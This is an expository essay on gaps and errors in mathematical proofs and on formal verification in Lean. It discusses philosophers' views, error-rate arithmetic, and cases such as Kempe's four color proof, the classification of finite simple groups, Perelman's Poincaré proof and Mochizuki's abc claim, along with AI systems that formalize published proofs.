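Pelc argues that anyone who draws confidence from an unseen formal proof has to show that checking it is at least theoretically possible. He does not claim that L is greater than M. Rav had earlier remarked that there is no theoretical limit on how many intermediate steps a reader can insert, and he concluded that proofs are in a sense infinite. Pelc drops that conclusion and relies only on there being no limit.

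Hamami's unfolding shows why length might be a problem. If every learned rule stood for ten simpler ones and the training had thirty layers, writing everything out would take 10³⁰ steps. But a lemma in a formal proof needs to be proved only once and can then be used many times. In Pelc's own archive, a theorem that depended on a million others would have a complete formal proof of at most about a billion steps, far fewer than M.

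Lean's Mathlib library lets users build on earlier theorems in much the same way, and mathematicians have used it to write machine-checked proofs of difficult recent results. Computers have stored and checked these proofs, so their length is manageable. Pelc limited his claim to "the present state of knowledge", and our knowledge of these theorems has changed since then. Lean does not use standard set theory, but Pelc allowed that other ordinary systems would work equally well.

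Pelc's argument still has some force for deep theorems that nobody has formalized. Readers of such a proof cannot judge an omission by comparing it with a formal version, so they have to ask whether they, or another expert, can supply the step. Hamami's account already has readers judge omissions this way, because it bases their confidence on rules they know. Pelc's argument counts mainly against Azzouni's claim that unseen formal proofs explain why mathematicians find a proof convincing.

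### Tanswell on multiple formalizations

An informal proof can usually be formalized in more than one way. To justify the step from an even square to an even root, one person might use the calculation with odd squares and another the Mathlib theorem about primes. In 2015 the philosopher Fenner Tanswell asked which formal version an informal proof depends on, and what prevents the same text from corresponding to both a correct formalization and an incorrect one.

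If Tanswell is right that the choice of how to complete an informal proof is open, there may be no single step that the author "left out", because the missing material depends on that choice. This is not a defect in itself, provided that at least one completion works and readers can find it.

Weatherall and Wolfson report that Avigad sees an advantage in having many ways to complete a proof, because readers then have a better chance of being right that at least one exists. Hamami answers Tanswell more directly, arguing that the relevant formal proofs are those that the routine translation produces, and that all of them are correct if a mathematician has correctly judged the informal proof to be rigorous. This answers the question for sound proofs but offers little help with a disputed one, because the guarantee assumes that the judgment was correct, which is what the dispute is about.

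### Logic as a model of mathematics

Weatherall and Wolfson agree that mathematicians can generally formalize correct proofs, but they think this is because logicians built their systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already used. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, said he wanted a formalism that reflected the reasoning in actual proofs as accurately as possible. If the systems fit informal proofs well, that shows the logicians succeeded. It does not show that logic is what makes informal proofs correct. Weatherall and Wolfson compare this with astronomy, where the slight difference between Mercury's orbit and the one that Newton's theory predicts is treated as a fault in the theory, not in the orbit.

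Weatherall and Wolfson test this idea by imagining a result that mathematicians accept after full scrutiny but that nobody can formalize in any known system. A defender of the standard view would have to conclude that the mathematicians were wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson expect that logicians would instead try to develop a new system. They offer no real example and doubt that a convincing one is possible, because someone could always look for another system in which the proof works.

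History does support the narrower claim that no single system can serve as the standard for all mathematics. Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic do not lead to a contradiction. Mathematicians value this proof, but Gödel had shown that any such proof must use a principle that goes beyond those axioms.

The comparison with Mercury works less well for everyday cases. When people formalizing the four color theorem and the Jordan curve theorem found missing steps, they filled them in and did not conclude that their logic was inadequate. Weatherall and Wolfson can account for this with another comparison. An engineer's model of the strain on a bridge may reveal a weak point, although the model is not what holds the bridge up. Likewise, a failed formalization can be good evidence that a step is defective without being what makes it defective.

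On their account, the proof is defective because it fails the standards mathematicians would accept after indefinite scrutiny and in light of all later mathematics. A referee cannot know whether a proof would meet those standards, so they still need some way to test a doubtful step. Trying to write the step out in more detail remains one of the best ways.

Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value, since a formally correct proof may establish something trivial and a mistaken argument may open up a field. Poincaré made a false claim about how to recognize a three-dimensional sphere, and the error led to the conjecture that Perelman later proved. But Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof cannot justify a theorem by itself. Poincaré's example therefore shows that mistakes can be fruitful, but it gives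 no reason to tolerate an omission that hides a mistake.

### Which proof has the computer checked?

Even when someone produces a formal proof of a theorem, it may still be unclear what this shows about the informal proof. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish two readings of the standard view. On the thin reading, a correct informal proof requires only that some formal proof of the theorem exists, while on the thick reading, the formal proof must also correspond to that particular informal proof.

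Some philosophers deliberately claim only the thin reading. Aberdein (2019), in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations*, accepts that every proof has a formal counterpart but does not require the two to have a similar structure. The thin reading puts almost no limit on what an author may omit. Even the earlier example that jumps from the axioms straight to the prime number theorem would satisfy it.

DeDeo and Duede argue that mathematicians usually want to know more than whether a theorem has a formal proof. If a theorem has a long, clumsy proof that everyone trusts and an elegant new proof that some people doubt, mathematicians would learn nothing new from a formal proof of the theorem unless it followed the elegant argument.

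An informal proof can be invalid even if its conclusion has a formal proof. For example, one faulty proof that there is no largest prime assumes that N is the largest prime and lets M be the product of all the numbers from 1 to N, plus one. No number from 2 to N divides M, so the proof concludes that M is prime. Since M is larger than N, this is a contradiction. But having no divisor from 2 to N does not show that M is prime. If N is 5, then M is 121, which is 11 × 11. Euclid's correct argument uses a prime factor of M, which need not be M itself. Lean can verify that there is no largest prime, but that does not repair the faulty step.

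The example is less clear-cut than DeDeo and Duede suggest, because the proof has assumed that N is the largest prime. Under that assumption, any factor of M strictly between 1 and M would be divisible by a prime no larger than N. That prime would also divide M, which is impossible, so M would have to be prime. A reader could fill the gap with this argument. The flawed but fixable argument about √12 is a clearer example, since a formal proof could reach that theorem without the false step.

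For a formal proof to correspond to an informal one, DeDeo and Duede require two things:

- **Adequate representation.** The formal statement and its definitions must express what the informal theorem means. A formal theorem about primes is useless, for example, if its definition of "prime" fits no number at all.
- **Tracking.** Each step of the informal proof must match one or more steps of the formal proof, in a way that preserves which steps depend on which. The order may change, and one informal step may become many formal ones.

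Hamami's routine translation would meet the tracking condition by design, because it replaces each step with an expansion of that step. People who use proof assistants work differently. They have to adopt the definitions already in their library, and they use commands that search for a proof by methods a person may find hard to follow. DeDeo and Duede also mention AlphaProof, an AI system that produced valid Lean proofs of Euclid's theorem with no clear trace of the steps a person might take.

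DeDeo and Duede's main example of the difference in scale is the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets whose elements have unusually few different sums. (It has been proved but is still called a conjecture.) The informal proof has about 13,000 words and 17 statements labeled as theorems, lemmas and so on. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations, which are named pieces of code that each state a definition or a result. Counting the numbered formulas and the definitions in the prose as well raises the informal total to about 100. Lean still has around nine times as many, slightly below DeDeo and Duede's factor of ten.

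A declaration can be a definition or a minor fact that no mathematician would bother to state, so these numbers do not mean that the published proof had hundreds of gaps. DeDeo and Duede see the large number as helpful because each declaration includes an explicit statement of what it is meant to establish. A person can compare these statements with the informal argument even when the code that proves them is unreadable. In effect, the project divides one hard question about tracking into many easier questions about representation.

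People still have to judge whether a formal proof corresponds to an informal one, and DeDeo and Duede describe three kinds of evidence for this. The two proofs may have visibly similar structures, the person who wrote the formal proof may have followed the informal one step by step, or each proof may help a reader understand the other. Any of these can mislead, so they count for more when they agree. The resulting confidence is like confidence in a well-tested scientific claim, which is less than the certainty the standard view seemed to offer.

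A machine-checked proof of a theorem does not always show that a step the author left unjustified was sound. It does if it supplies the missing reason at the corresponding point. If it proves the theorem in a different way, the theorem still holds, but the author's step may be false.

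## How often are accepted proofs wrong, and do the errors lie in omitted steps?

Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long proof likely to contain an error. If each step of a 1,000-step proof is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Avigad uses similar arithmetic to ask how readers who make mistakes could tell that a long formal proof exists. In his example, a reader with a 1 percent chance of misjudging each step has about a 37 percent chance of judging a 100-step proof correctly, and less than a 2 percent chance with 400 steps. Formal proofs of quite simple results about whole numbers can take thousands of steps, and most papers also depend on earlier papers, which may contain errors.

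At these rates, most published theorems would lack a sound proof, and mathematicians could hardly build on one another's work for generations. Yet they do, and Avigad looks for the explanation in how they write and organize proofs.

### Avigad's answer

Mathematicians reduce what a reader has to check. For example, every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and a similar theorem holds for the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A reader who knows the first proof only has to check where the two kinds of number differ. Dividing a proof into lemmas also helps, because a reader can check each lemma separately and an author can often repair one without changing the rest. The mathematician Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that a typical paper of over 100 pages on partial differential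 equations falls into five or six nearly separate parts. If 980 of the 1,000 steps were so familiar that nobody could get them wrong, the other 20 would all be right with probability 0.98.

Mathematicians also make errors easier to see. They often state a lemma as generally as they can, which leads readers to look for a counterexample. Suppose a proof about groups (algebraic systems with one operation, written like multiplication) uses the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ. An experienced reader knows that ab and ba differ in some groups, tries the rule on the smallest of these, which has six elements, and sees it fail. Avigad also recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a computer calculation that gave a negative answer for a sum with no negative terms. Borwein counted this in the program's favor, because nobody would accept such an obvious error. In the 1,000-step example, a check that caught nine out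 of ten errors would raise the probability that the whole proof is right from 0.37 to 0.90.

Finally, mathematicians can often reach a result in more than one way. If three independent arguments for a claim each have a 25 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, has more than 200 published proofs, and authors often give a second reason even for a single step.

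Avigad presents these ideas as a first step and does not measure how much reliability each one adds. They suggest that leaving out familiar steps can make a proof more reliable, because readers can then focus on the steps most likely to be wrong. But a false step can also look familiar, as in the argument about √4.

### Where independence fails

The figure of 0.37 assumes that errors occur independently, but real errors probably cluster. An author who misunderstands a definition may go wrong everywhere they use it. If errors always came in groups of ten and the average number per proof stayed the same, about 90 percent of proofs would contain none. In this respect the puzzle makes mathematics look less reliable than it is.

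A second reader helps less when both readers tend to miss the same errors. If each catches nine out of ten errors, adding the second raises the probability of catching an error from 0.90 to 0.99, but only if the errors the first reader missed are no harder than the others for the second to find. Referees in the same field have learned the same techniques and tend to be suspicious of the same things. In *Accepted Proofs*, the number theorist Granville (2023) asks whether experts think so much alike that a plausible mistake can get past all of them.

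Mathematicians also rely on trust in an author or journal when they choose which results to build on, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). This creates a similar problem, because a theorem that ten authors cite on trust has had no more checking than if only one had cited it.

A result may be false even after two proofs of it have been published. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published an incorrect proof of a claim in number theory, and George Whaples later published another incorrect proof of it. In 1948 Shianghao Wang found a counterexample.

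### What the error counts measure

How often accepted proofs are wrong depends on what counts as wrong. A proof may contain a false sentence that does not affect the argument, it may contain a broken step that experts can repair, or its theorem may be false. The best-known figures do not separate these three cases.

In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a catalogue, about 130 pages long, of errors by mathematicians, including many famous ones. It gives no error rate, because Lecat did not count the correct results from the same period. It also includes only errors that somebody had found, and errors in a paper that nobody uses may never be found, because published errors usually come to light when somebody uses the result.

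A former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* is usually credited with the often repeated remark that about half of published proofs are incomplete or contain errors. The fuller version adds that the theorems are essentially true. The figure is an impression, not based on a sample, and "incomplete" is not defined. If omitting any step makes a proof incomplete, the figure should be close to 100 percent.

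In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) counted mistakes more systematically, using a checker they built on the AI model GPT-5. But they studied published papers about AI, many of which report experiments, so their results are weak evidence about mathematical proofs.

The closest thing to a systematic count of errors in pure mathematics covers the statements of theorems. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand, in Lean, the main theorem of each of 50 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020. They reviewed the Lean versions themselves, then had AI models compare them with the papers. The comparison found seven papers in which the printed theorem was false because it lacked an assumption. The team's own review had also found a few missing assumptions, so the full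 number may be higher.

According to one of the seven theorems, a certain probability is at most the product of a constant, a second quantity and the logarithm of a number ℓ. This is false when ℓ = 1, because the logarithm is then 0 and the probability is always greater than 0. The paper did not mention that ℓ has to be at least 2. Another theorem fails for polynomials with no variables.

Browning and colleagues describe essentially all of these slips as trivial, and most expert readers would probably supply the missing assumption without noticing. So at least 14 percent of the theorems were false as printed, but this figure does not estimate how many were false as intended. By 2 October 2026, other teams had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. These proofs support the theorems, but they may not follow the published arguments. Nobody has shown that the remaining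 ten are false. The sample was not random, because the team started with the statements that were easiest to write in Lean and could include few from areas such as differential geometry.

### Where the error lay in some well-known cases

The four color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any map so that regions with a common border have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood refuted it. Kempe had correctly shown that every map contains a region with at most five neighbors. His plan was to set such a region, P, aside, color the rest of the map with four colors and then find a color for P. The difficult case is when P has five neighbors that already use all four colors. Suppose that, going around P, the neighbors are blue, red, yellow, green and red. Kempe's argument then runs roughly as follows:

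1. Start from the blue neighbor and collect every region that can be reached through blue and yellow regions alone. If the yellow neighbor is not in this group, swap blue and yellow throughout the group. No neighbor is blue any longer, so P can be blue.
2. If the yellow neighbor is in the group, a chain of blue and yellow regions connects it to the blue neighbor. The same reasoning with green in place of yellow either frees blue for P or gives a chain of blue and green regions from the blue neighbor to the green one. Suppose that both chains exist.
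3. The blue-yellow chain and P together form a ring that separates the first red neighbor from the green neighbor. Swapping red and green around the first red neighbor therefore turns it green and leaves the green neighbor alone.
4. The blue-green chain and P likewise separate the second red neighbor from the yellow neighbor. Swapping red and yellow around the second red neighbor turns it yellow.
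5. No neighbor is red now, so P can be red.

Either swap in steps 3 and 4 would be sound on its own. But the two chains can cross at a blue region, and then the first swap may turn some green regions in the blue-green chain red. This can break the ring that step 4 relies on, and the second swap may then turn the yellow neighbor red. Kempe needed to show that the first swap could not interfere with the second, but he omitted that step, and that claim is false.

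Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen found it was wrong in 1891. So for about ten years the theorem had two published proofs, both invalid. Much of Kempe's argument was sound, though. That part is enough to prove that five colors suffice, and the successful proof of 1976, like Kempe's, worked by reducing a map to a smaller one.

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, made two errors that went unrecognized for years. One was in a theorem he published with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991, about describing the shapes studied in topology in purely algebraic terms. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998, but Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013. Granville attributes the delay to Voevodsky's wish to find out where his intuition had gone wrong. Voevodsky recalled that Simpson had not been able to show where the mistake was, so either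 paper could have been wrong. The proof therefore failed Easwaran's convertibility condition, which requires that a reader with a counterexample be able to find the step that fails. For the same reason, the error is hard to classify as an omission or a false statement.

Voevodsky's other error was in a paper from the early 1990s that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory that brings methods from topology into algebraic geometry. Mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work for years. While lecturing on it in 1999 and 2000, Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false. The paper had stated the lemma and given a proof of it. He replaced it with a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for the applications. Granville quotes Voevodsky's later remark that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments known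 to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail".

Granville also helped uncover an error in a major advance on short gaps between primes, which Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced in 2003. Their preprint set out the new ideas in full but only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas. Experts believed these lemmas because the literature contained similar ones. When Granville and his colleague Soundararajan asked for more detail, Goldston and Yıldırım replied that one lemma was proving stubborn but that they expected to sort it out soon. Granville and Soundararajan then developed the method further and deduced that infinitely many gaps between primes are no larger than 16. This seemed too good to be true, so they rechecked their steps and found a counterexample to the stubborn lemma, which held in low dimensions but failed in high ones. Readers had known that part of the proof was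 missing but assumed it would be easy to supply. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with Janos Pintz.

Daniel Biss's topology paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* contained a mistake in Proposition 4.5 that invalidated the main result. Nikolai Mnev told Biss about the mistake privately and made it public four years later. Granville notes that in more abstract fields such mistakes often lie in the definitions or the simplest arguments, because readers examine those least.

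Granville, who edits several journals, considers misused citations a common source of error, though none of these cases involves one. For instance, an author may assume at the start of a paper that all the functions in it are smooth, and not repeat this in each theorem. Someone who later copies a theorem word for word may apply it to a function that is not smooth. A referee would have to read the cited paper, or know from experience when such a result holds, to notice the error.

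So errors occur in written steps as well as omitted ones. Asking for the missing reason would have exposed the mistakes of Kempe and of Goldston and Yıldırım. But Voevodsky's lemma already had a written proof, and readers had to check that proof carefully to find the error.

### What formalization finds

Famous errors are unlikely to be typical. Published proofs that have been formalized are a broader sample, but people tend to formalize theorems they consider important and already believe, so this sample may make the literature look more reliable than it is.

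In a discussion with Paulson on a mailing list for Isabelle users, Eberl wrote that formalizing any nontrivial paper proof will probably reveal mistakes, gaps or missing cases, which he considered at most a slight exaggeration. He gave an example of a proof that had no easy repair, where the solution was to prove a stronger statement by a much more complicated argument.

Other proofs have needed much less. Maryna Viazovska and her co-authors proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in 24 dimensions. The company Math, Inc. gave its AI system Gauss only their paper, and Scientific American reports that Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean code, which has since passed verification. The company's systems can correct minor errors in a paper as they go, so the printed proof may have contained some.

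The best-known recent error came to light during Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's last theorem. Antoine Chambert-Loir discovered that an argument in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby did not work, and New Scientist reported this in December 2024 under the headline *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*. The paper is about divided powers, an algebraic tool that underlies crystalline cohomology, which Buzzard's team planned to use. Mathematicians had relied on this theory for decades without trouble, and a later book turned out to contain a different proof of the result the team needed. This illustrates Avigad's point about having several routes to a theorem. Buzzard's *Formalizing Fermat* (2025) lists the holes the project found in old mathematics among its unexpected consequences.

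None of these gaps prevented a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that in August 2026 the AI model Claude completed a formal proof of the theorem in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

Some formalizations do find false lemmas. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that formalized a published paper by Pham and found explicit counterexamples to one of its lemmas. In the printed proof, Pham shrinks a structure called a tower and asserts that the smaller tower keeps a certain property. This requires a condition that is false in general. Pham, like Kempe, stated the conclusion but not the assumption behind it. The lemma was used to prove an important bound, so the Lean version had to assume the bound as an axiom. The bound may still be true.

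A formalization can fail because of mistakes in the formalization rather than in the paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports an AI system's work on a paper about a problem of Erdős and Graham. The system found a gap in the published proof and still proved all four target theorems, but most of its repairs were to its own plan for the formal proof. One estimate in that plan reduced to 1 ≤ 0 in some cases. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the literature on finite simple groups, records errors in the sources separately from unstated conventions and from bad translations into Lean. Any error rate for published proofs depends on this distinction. In the *Annals* study, the AI audit found mistakes in the team's own Lean statements for 11 papers, while the papers that lacked an assumption numbered seven.

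Authors have also begun to formalize their own work. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that its developers tried on three of their own papers. They think the gaps that formalization reveals usually don't affect a paper's main conclusions. A false statement can usually be fixed in many ways, and the system asks the author before making a repair that would substantially change a main result.

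*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI reviewers read the manuscript and missed gaps in two of its cases. The AI model GPT-5.6-Sol found the gaps on the second day of formalizing the paper and repaired them. Because the manuscript was new, this example doesn't help estimate the error rate for published proofs, but it shows that several reviewers can overlook the same gap, as the human readers of Voevodsky's lemma did. In the first Lean version, two parts of the main theorem still depended on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from those in the paper. Only a comparison with the manuscript revealed this.

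## When have gaps kept a proof from being accepted?

In most of the cases so far, mathematicians accepted a proof and found the gap later. But sometimes specialists know or claim that something is missing before the theorem's status is settled. Mathematicians used the classification of finite simple groups for about twenty years while its proof lacked more than a thousand pages of argument. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture left out several hundred pages of detail but won general acceptance within four years. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture runs to about 600 pages, and most specialists reject it because of a single step.

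### The missing quasithin case

A simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. According to Scientific American, the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors.

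Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. He was wrong about one case, the quasithin groups. Roughly speaking, these resemble groups of very small matrices whose entries come from number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but never finished or published the manuscript. The quasithin groups could therefore still have included an unknown simple group, which would have made the theorem false.

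Specialists in the field learned of the problem well before most users of the theorem. In a 2004 survey, the group theorist Michael Aschbacher wrote that twenty years earlier he would have called the classification a theorem. Ten years earlier he still often did, although he knew that formally it was not one, because experts had by then realized that nobody had fully worked out the quasithin case. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in an interview that he had argued about this with group theorists for years. They told him that there was no gap, only something that had not been written down, and mentioned the incomplete 800-page manuscript, but he could see no difference between the two.

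Fallis's categories help explain the disagreement. If Mason or anyone else had had a full argument, the gap would have been enthymematic and the group theorists' answer would have been reasonable, but nobody had one. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took seven years to classify the quasithin groups, and they found no new simple group. Their proof, published in 2004, runs to more than 1,200 pages in two volumes.

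Meanwhile, mathematicians had used the classification to prove many other results. For example, suppose a group of rearrangements can move any six of its objects to any six places in any order. The classification implies that the group contains either all rearrangements of the objects or exactly those made from an even number of swaps, and mathematicians know no other proof of this. Authors commonly stated when a result depended on the classification. Readers therefore knew which theorems they would have to re-examine if the missing case could not be proved, although the disclosure did not make those theorems any more certain.

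After the work of 2004, the proof still lacked a small case that had been overlooked because of an old error in a calculation about one of the sporadic groups. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon dealt with it in 2008. Solomon also belongs to a team that is rewriting the whole proof in a more orderly form, a project that Rachel Thomas describes in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*. He, Aschbacher, Smith and Richard Lyons have also published a 350-page overview that makes it easier for a newcomer to find out what each part of the proof is supposed to do.

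### The classification in Lean

The first major step of the classification is the Feit–Thompson theorem of 1963, which states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that its simple building blocks all have prime order. Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim* reports that Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took more than six years to formalize the theorem. They finished in 2012, using the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. A Lean version followed in July 2026, according to the project page *odd-order* (2026).

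By November 2026 the company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the entire classification of finite simple groups. Kevin Buzzard discusses it in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, a library whose code is both written and reviewed by AI systems, according to the *TauCeti* project page. The file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these lines matter for the theorem's meaning, because they define the groups in the classification. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions.

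He thinks the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. If one of the definitions described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and Lean could not have accepted a proof of it.

This reasoning detects a missing entry, but not one defined too broadly. If the definition of some family accidentally included groups that are not simple, the formal theorem would still be true, but it would be weaker than the classification. One safeguard would be to prove the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple. In a discussion preserved in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Johan Commelin suggested proving that the groups are simple as a good warm-up. Another safeguard would be to compare the definitions with an earlier version written by people. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn,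 2019) states the theorem in Lean without proof and defines most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy.

If the definitions are correct, the formal proof removes the remaining doubt about the theorem, though not about every article in the original literature.

### Perelman's three preprints

The Poincaré conjecture states that if a three-dimensional space is finite in extent and has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point, then it is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending. It was the only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems solved before November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026). Perelman posted his proof online in three preprints, totaling 68 pages, between November 2002 and July 2003.

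The argument follows a plan that Richard Hamilton had started in 1982:

1. Let the shape of the space change over time so that its curvature evens out, somewhat as heat spreads through metal. This process is called Ricci flow.
2. In some places the space may pinch into a thin neck, where the curvature grows without limit and the flow cannot continue. Hamilton could not rule out certain awkward shapes near these points.
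3. Perelman found quantities that behave predictably under the flow and used them to exclude the awkward shapes. It is then possible to cut the neck, cap both ends and restart the flow.
4. If every loop in the original space can shrink to a point, all the pieces disappear after a finite time. Working backward through the cuts shows that the space was a sphere.

Experts could see that the third step contained the new ideas and that Perelman had justified many of its estimates only briefly. He lectured on the proof in the United States in spring 2003 and answered questions, but he did not expand the preprints or send them to a journal.

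Three teams wrote out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott began posting section-by-section notes on Perelman's preprints in 2003, and the published version has about 270 pages. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published an article of more than 300 pages in 2006. John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book of more than 500 pages, which covers the Poincaré conjecture but not the more general geometrization conjecture, which Perelman also claimed to have proved.

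Near the end of the second preprint, Perelman stated a theorem he needed for geometrization but openly left out its proof, which he promised in a separate paper. That paper never appeared, and several groups of mathematicians supplied their own proofs. This did not affect the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, because the third preprint gives a shorter proof that avoids the theorem.

The teams wrote far more than Perelman had, but they did not share the credit for the proof. Cao and Zhu at first seemed to claim some of that credit. They titled their article "a complete proof" of the two conjectures, and did not say in the abstract that the proof was Perelman's. After protests, they changed the title to call it Hamilton and Perelman's proof and presented the article as an exposition.

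The distinction depends on what kind of work was needed to fill the gaps. Perelman's proof was corrigible in D'Alessandro's sense, because Kleiner and Lott could repair every problem they found using his own methods. They therefore count as having explained his theorem. Aschbacher and Smith count as having proved the quasithin theorem, because the earlier proof gave no method that a competent reader could simply have carried out.

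Having several teams also mattered. They worked largely separately, published at different times and did not depend on Perelman, who had withdrawn from the profession by 2006. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute asks for an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards a Millennium prize. It awarded Perelman the prize in 2010 although he had published the proof only as preprints, and he declined it.

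### Mochizuki and Corollary 3.12

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c, where a and b are positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, meaning that for every number ε greater than 0, however small, only finitely many of these sums have c greater than d raised to the power 1 + ε.

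In August 2012 Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four long papers that claimed to prove the conjecture by a new method, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). Few mathematicians could read them. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, published that November, O'Neil (2012) argued that a proof has to convince other mathematicians and that its author is responsible for convincing them. In her view the conjecture was still unproved, whether or not the papers contained a mistake.

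Many mathematicians were more patient because of Mochizuki's record. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) recounts that they assumed the proof was sound and that they had to catch up. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 failed to spread understanding of the proof. In late 2017 Peter Scholze, a number theorist who received the Fields Medal the following year, wrote in a blog comment that he could not follow the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The bound that leads to the abc conjecture depends on this corollary. In March 2018 he and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and concluded that there was no proof.

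A simplified model from Mochizuki's own *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) makes the disputed step easier to see. The model has two separate copies of the whole numbers and matches each x in the second copy with its Nth power in the first, for some chosen whole number N. If N is 2, then 3 is matched with 9 and 5 with 25. This matching preserves multiplication but not addition. The product 3 × 5 = 15 is matched with 225, which is 9 × 25, but the sum 3 + 5 = 8 is matched with 64, while 9 + 25 is 34.

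Now measure the size of a number by its logarithm, which is roughly its number of digits. Taking the Nth power multiplies this size by N. An object of size h in the second copy is therefore matched with one of size N × h in the first. Mochizuki claims that IUT makes it possible to measure both objects on one scale, and that their sizes then differ by at most a small error C. In the model this gives

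> N × h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1).

For instance, if N = 2 and C = 5, h could be at most 5. Mathematicians can attach certain curves to the sum a + b = c, and a limit of this kind on the size of those curves would imply the abc conjecture.

Scholze and Stix objected that nothing in the papers justifies a small C. Using different scales for two copies does not limit h, just as measuring a table in meters or centimeters does not limit its length. Comparing the sizes requires converting between the scales, and a consistent conversion brings back the factor N. One can ignore that factor only by allowing an error large enough to hide it. In the model, C would have to be at least (N − 1) × h. Even at that minimum, the inequality becomes N × h ≤ N × h, which is true for every h and so does not limit it. Scholze and Stix thought the problem was too severe for small changes to fix.

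Mochizuki answered that the fault lay in his critics' simplifications and that his proof had no gap. In the model, the shared object is x in one copy and at the same time the Nth power of x in the other. He says that his critics treat the copies as redundant and merge them, so that the two descriptions no longer hold at once. His later reply, *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, compares this to treating the two ends of a line segment as redundant copies of a point and merging them, which turns the segment into a loop.

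This reply gives a reason to keep the copies apart, and merging them can indeed turn a correct argument into a wrong one. But the argument still has to compare the two sizes on one scale at the end. Scholze and Stix asked why the error stays small in that comparison, and the reply helps only if a reader can find the reason in the papers.

The four papers appeared in 2021 in a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute. He was the journal's editor in chief, but the editors said he had taken no part in the decision to publish them. Publication changed few minds. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit wrote in the blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that belief in the proof seemed confined to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham. Woit is a harsh critic of the theory, but the German magazine Spektrum also reports, in *Eine neue Geometrie*, that most of the field considers the conjecture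 open.

A third position has attracted little support. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) agrees with Scholze and Stix that Mochizuki never proved that the many different structures his method needs exist, but argues that they were wrong to conclude that such structures cannot exist. Joshi offers his own construction, intended to repair the proof, but Mochizuki has rejected Joshi's work.

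### The attempts to put the step into Lean

Two groups are now trying to formalize the argument. Mochizuki's own group has a five-stage plan that starts with the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In April 2026 he said the work was in the early, "skeletal" part of that stage, and the code was not yet public. He regards the logic as simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it, because a machine-readable record would leave no room for misreading.

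The skeletal code covers only the last portion of the passage. That portion starts from a statement Mochizuki calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the published papers. He also reorganizes the theory into what he calls black boxes. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the properties assigned to such a box. Somebody still has to prove that the objects in IUT have those properties, and a critic could accept the code but dispute that they do.

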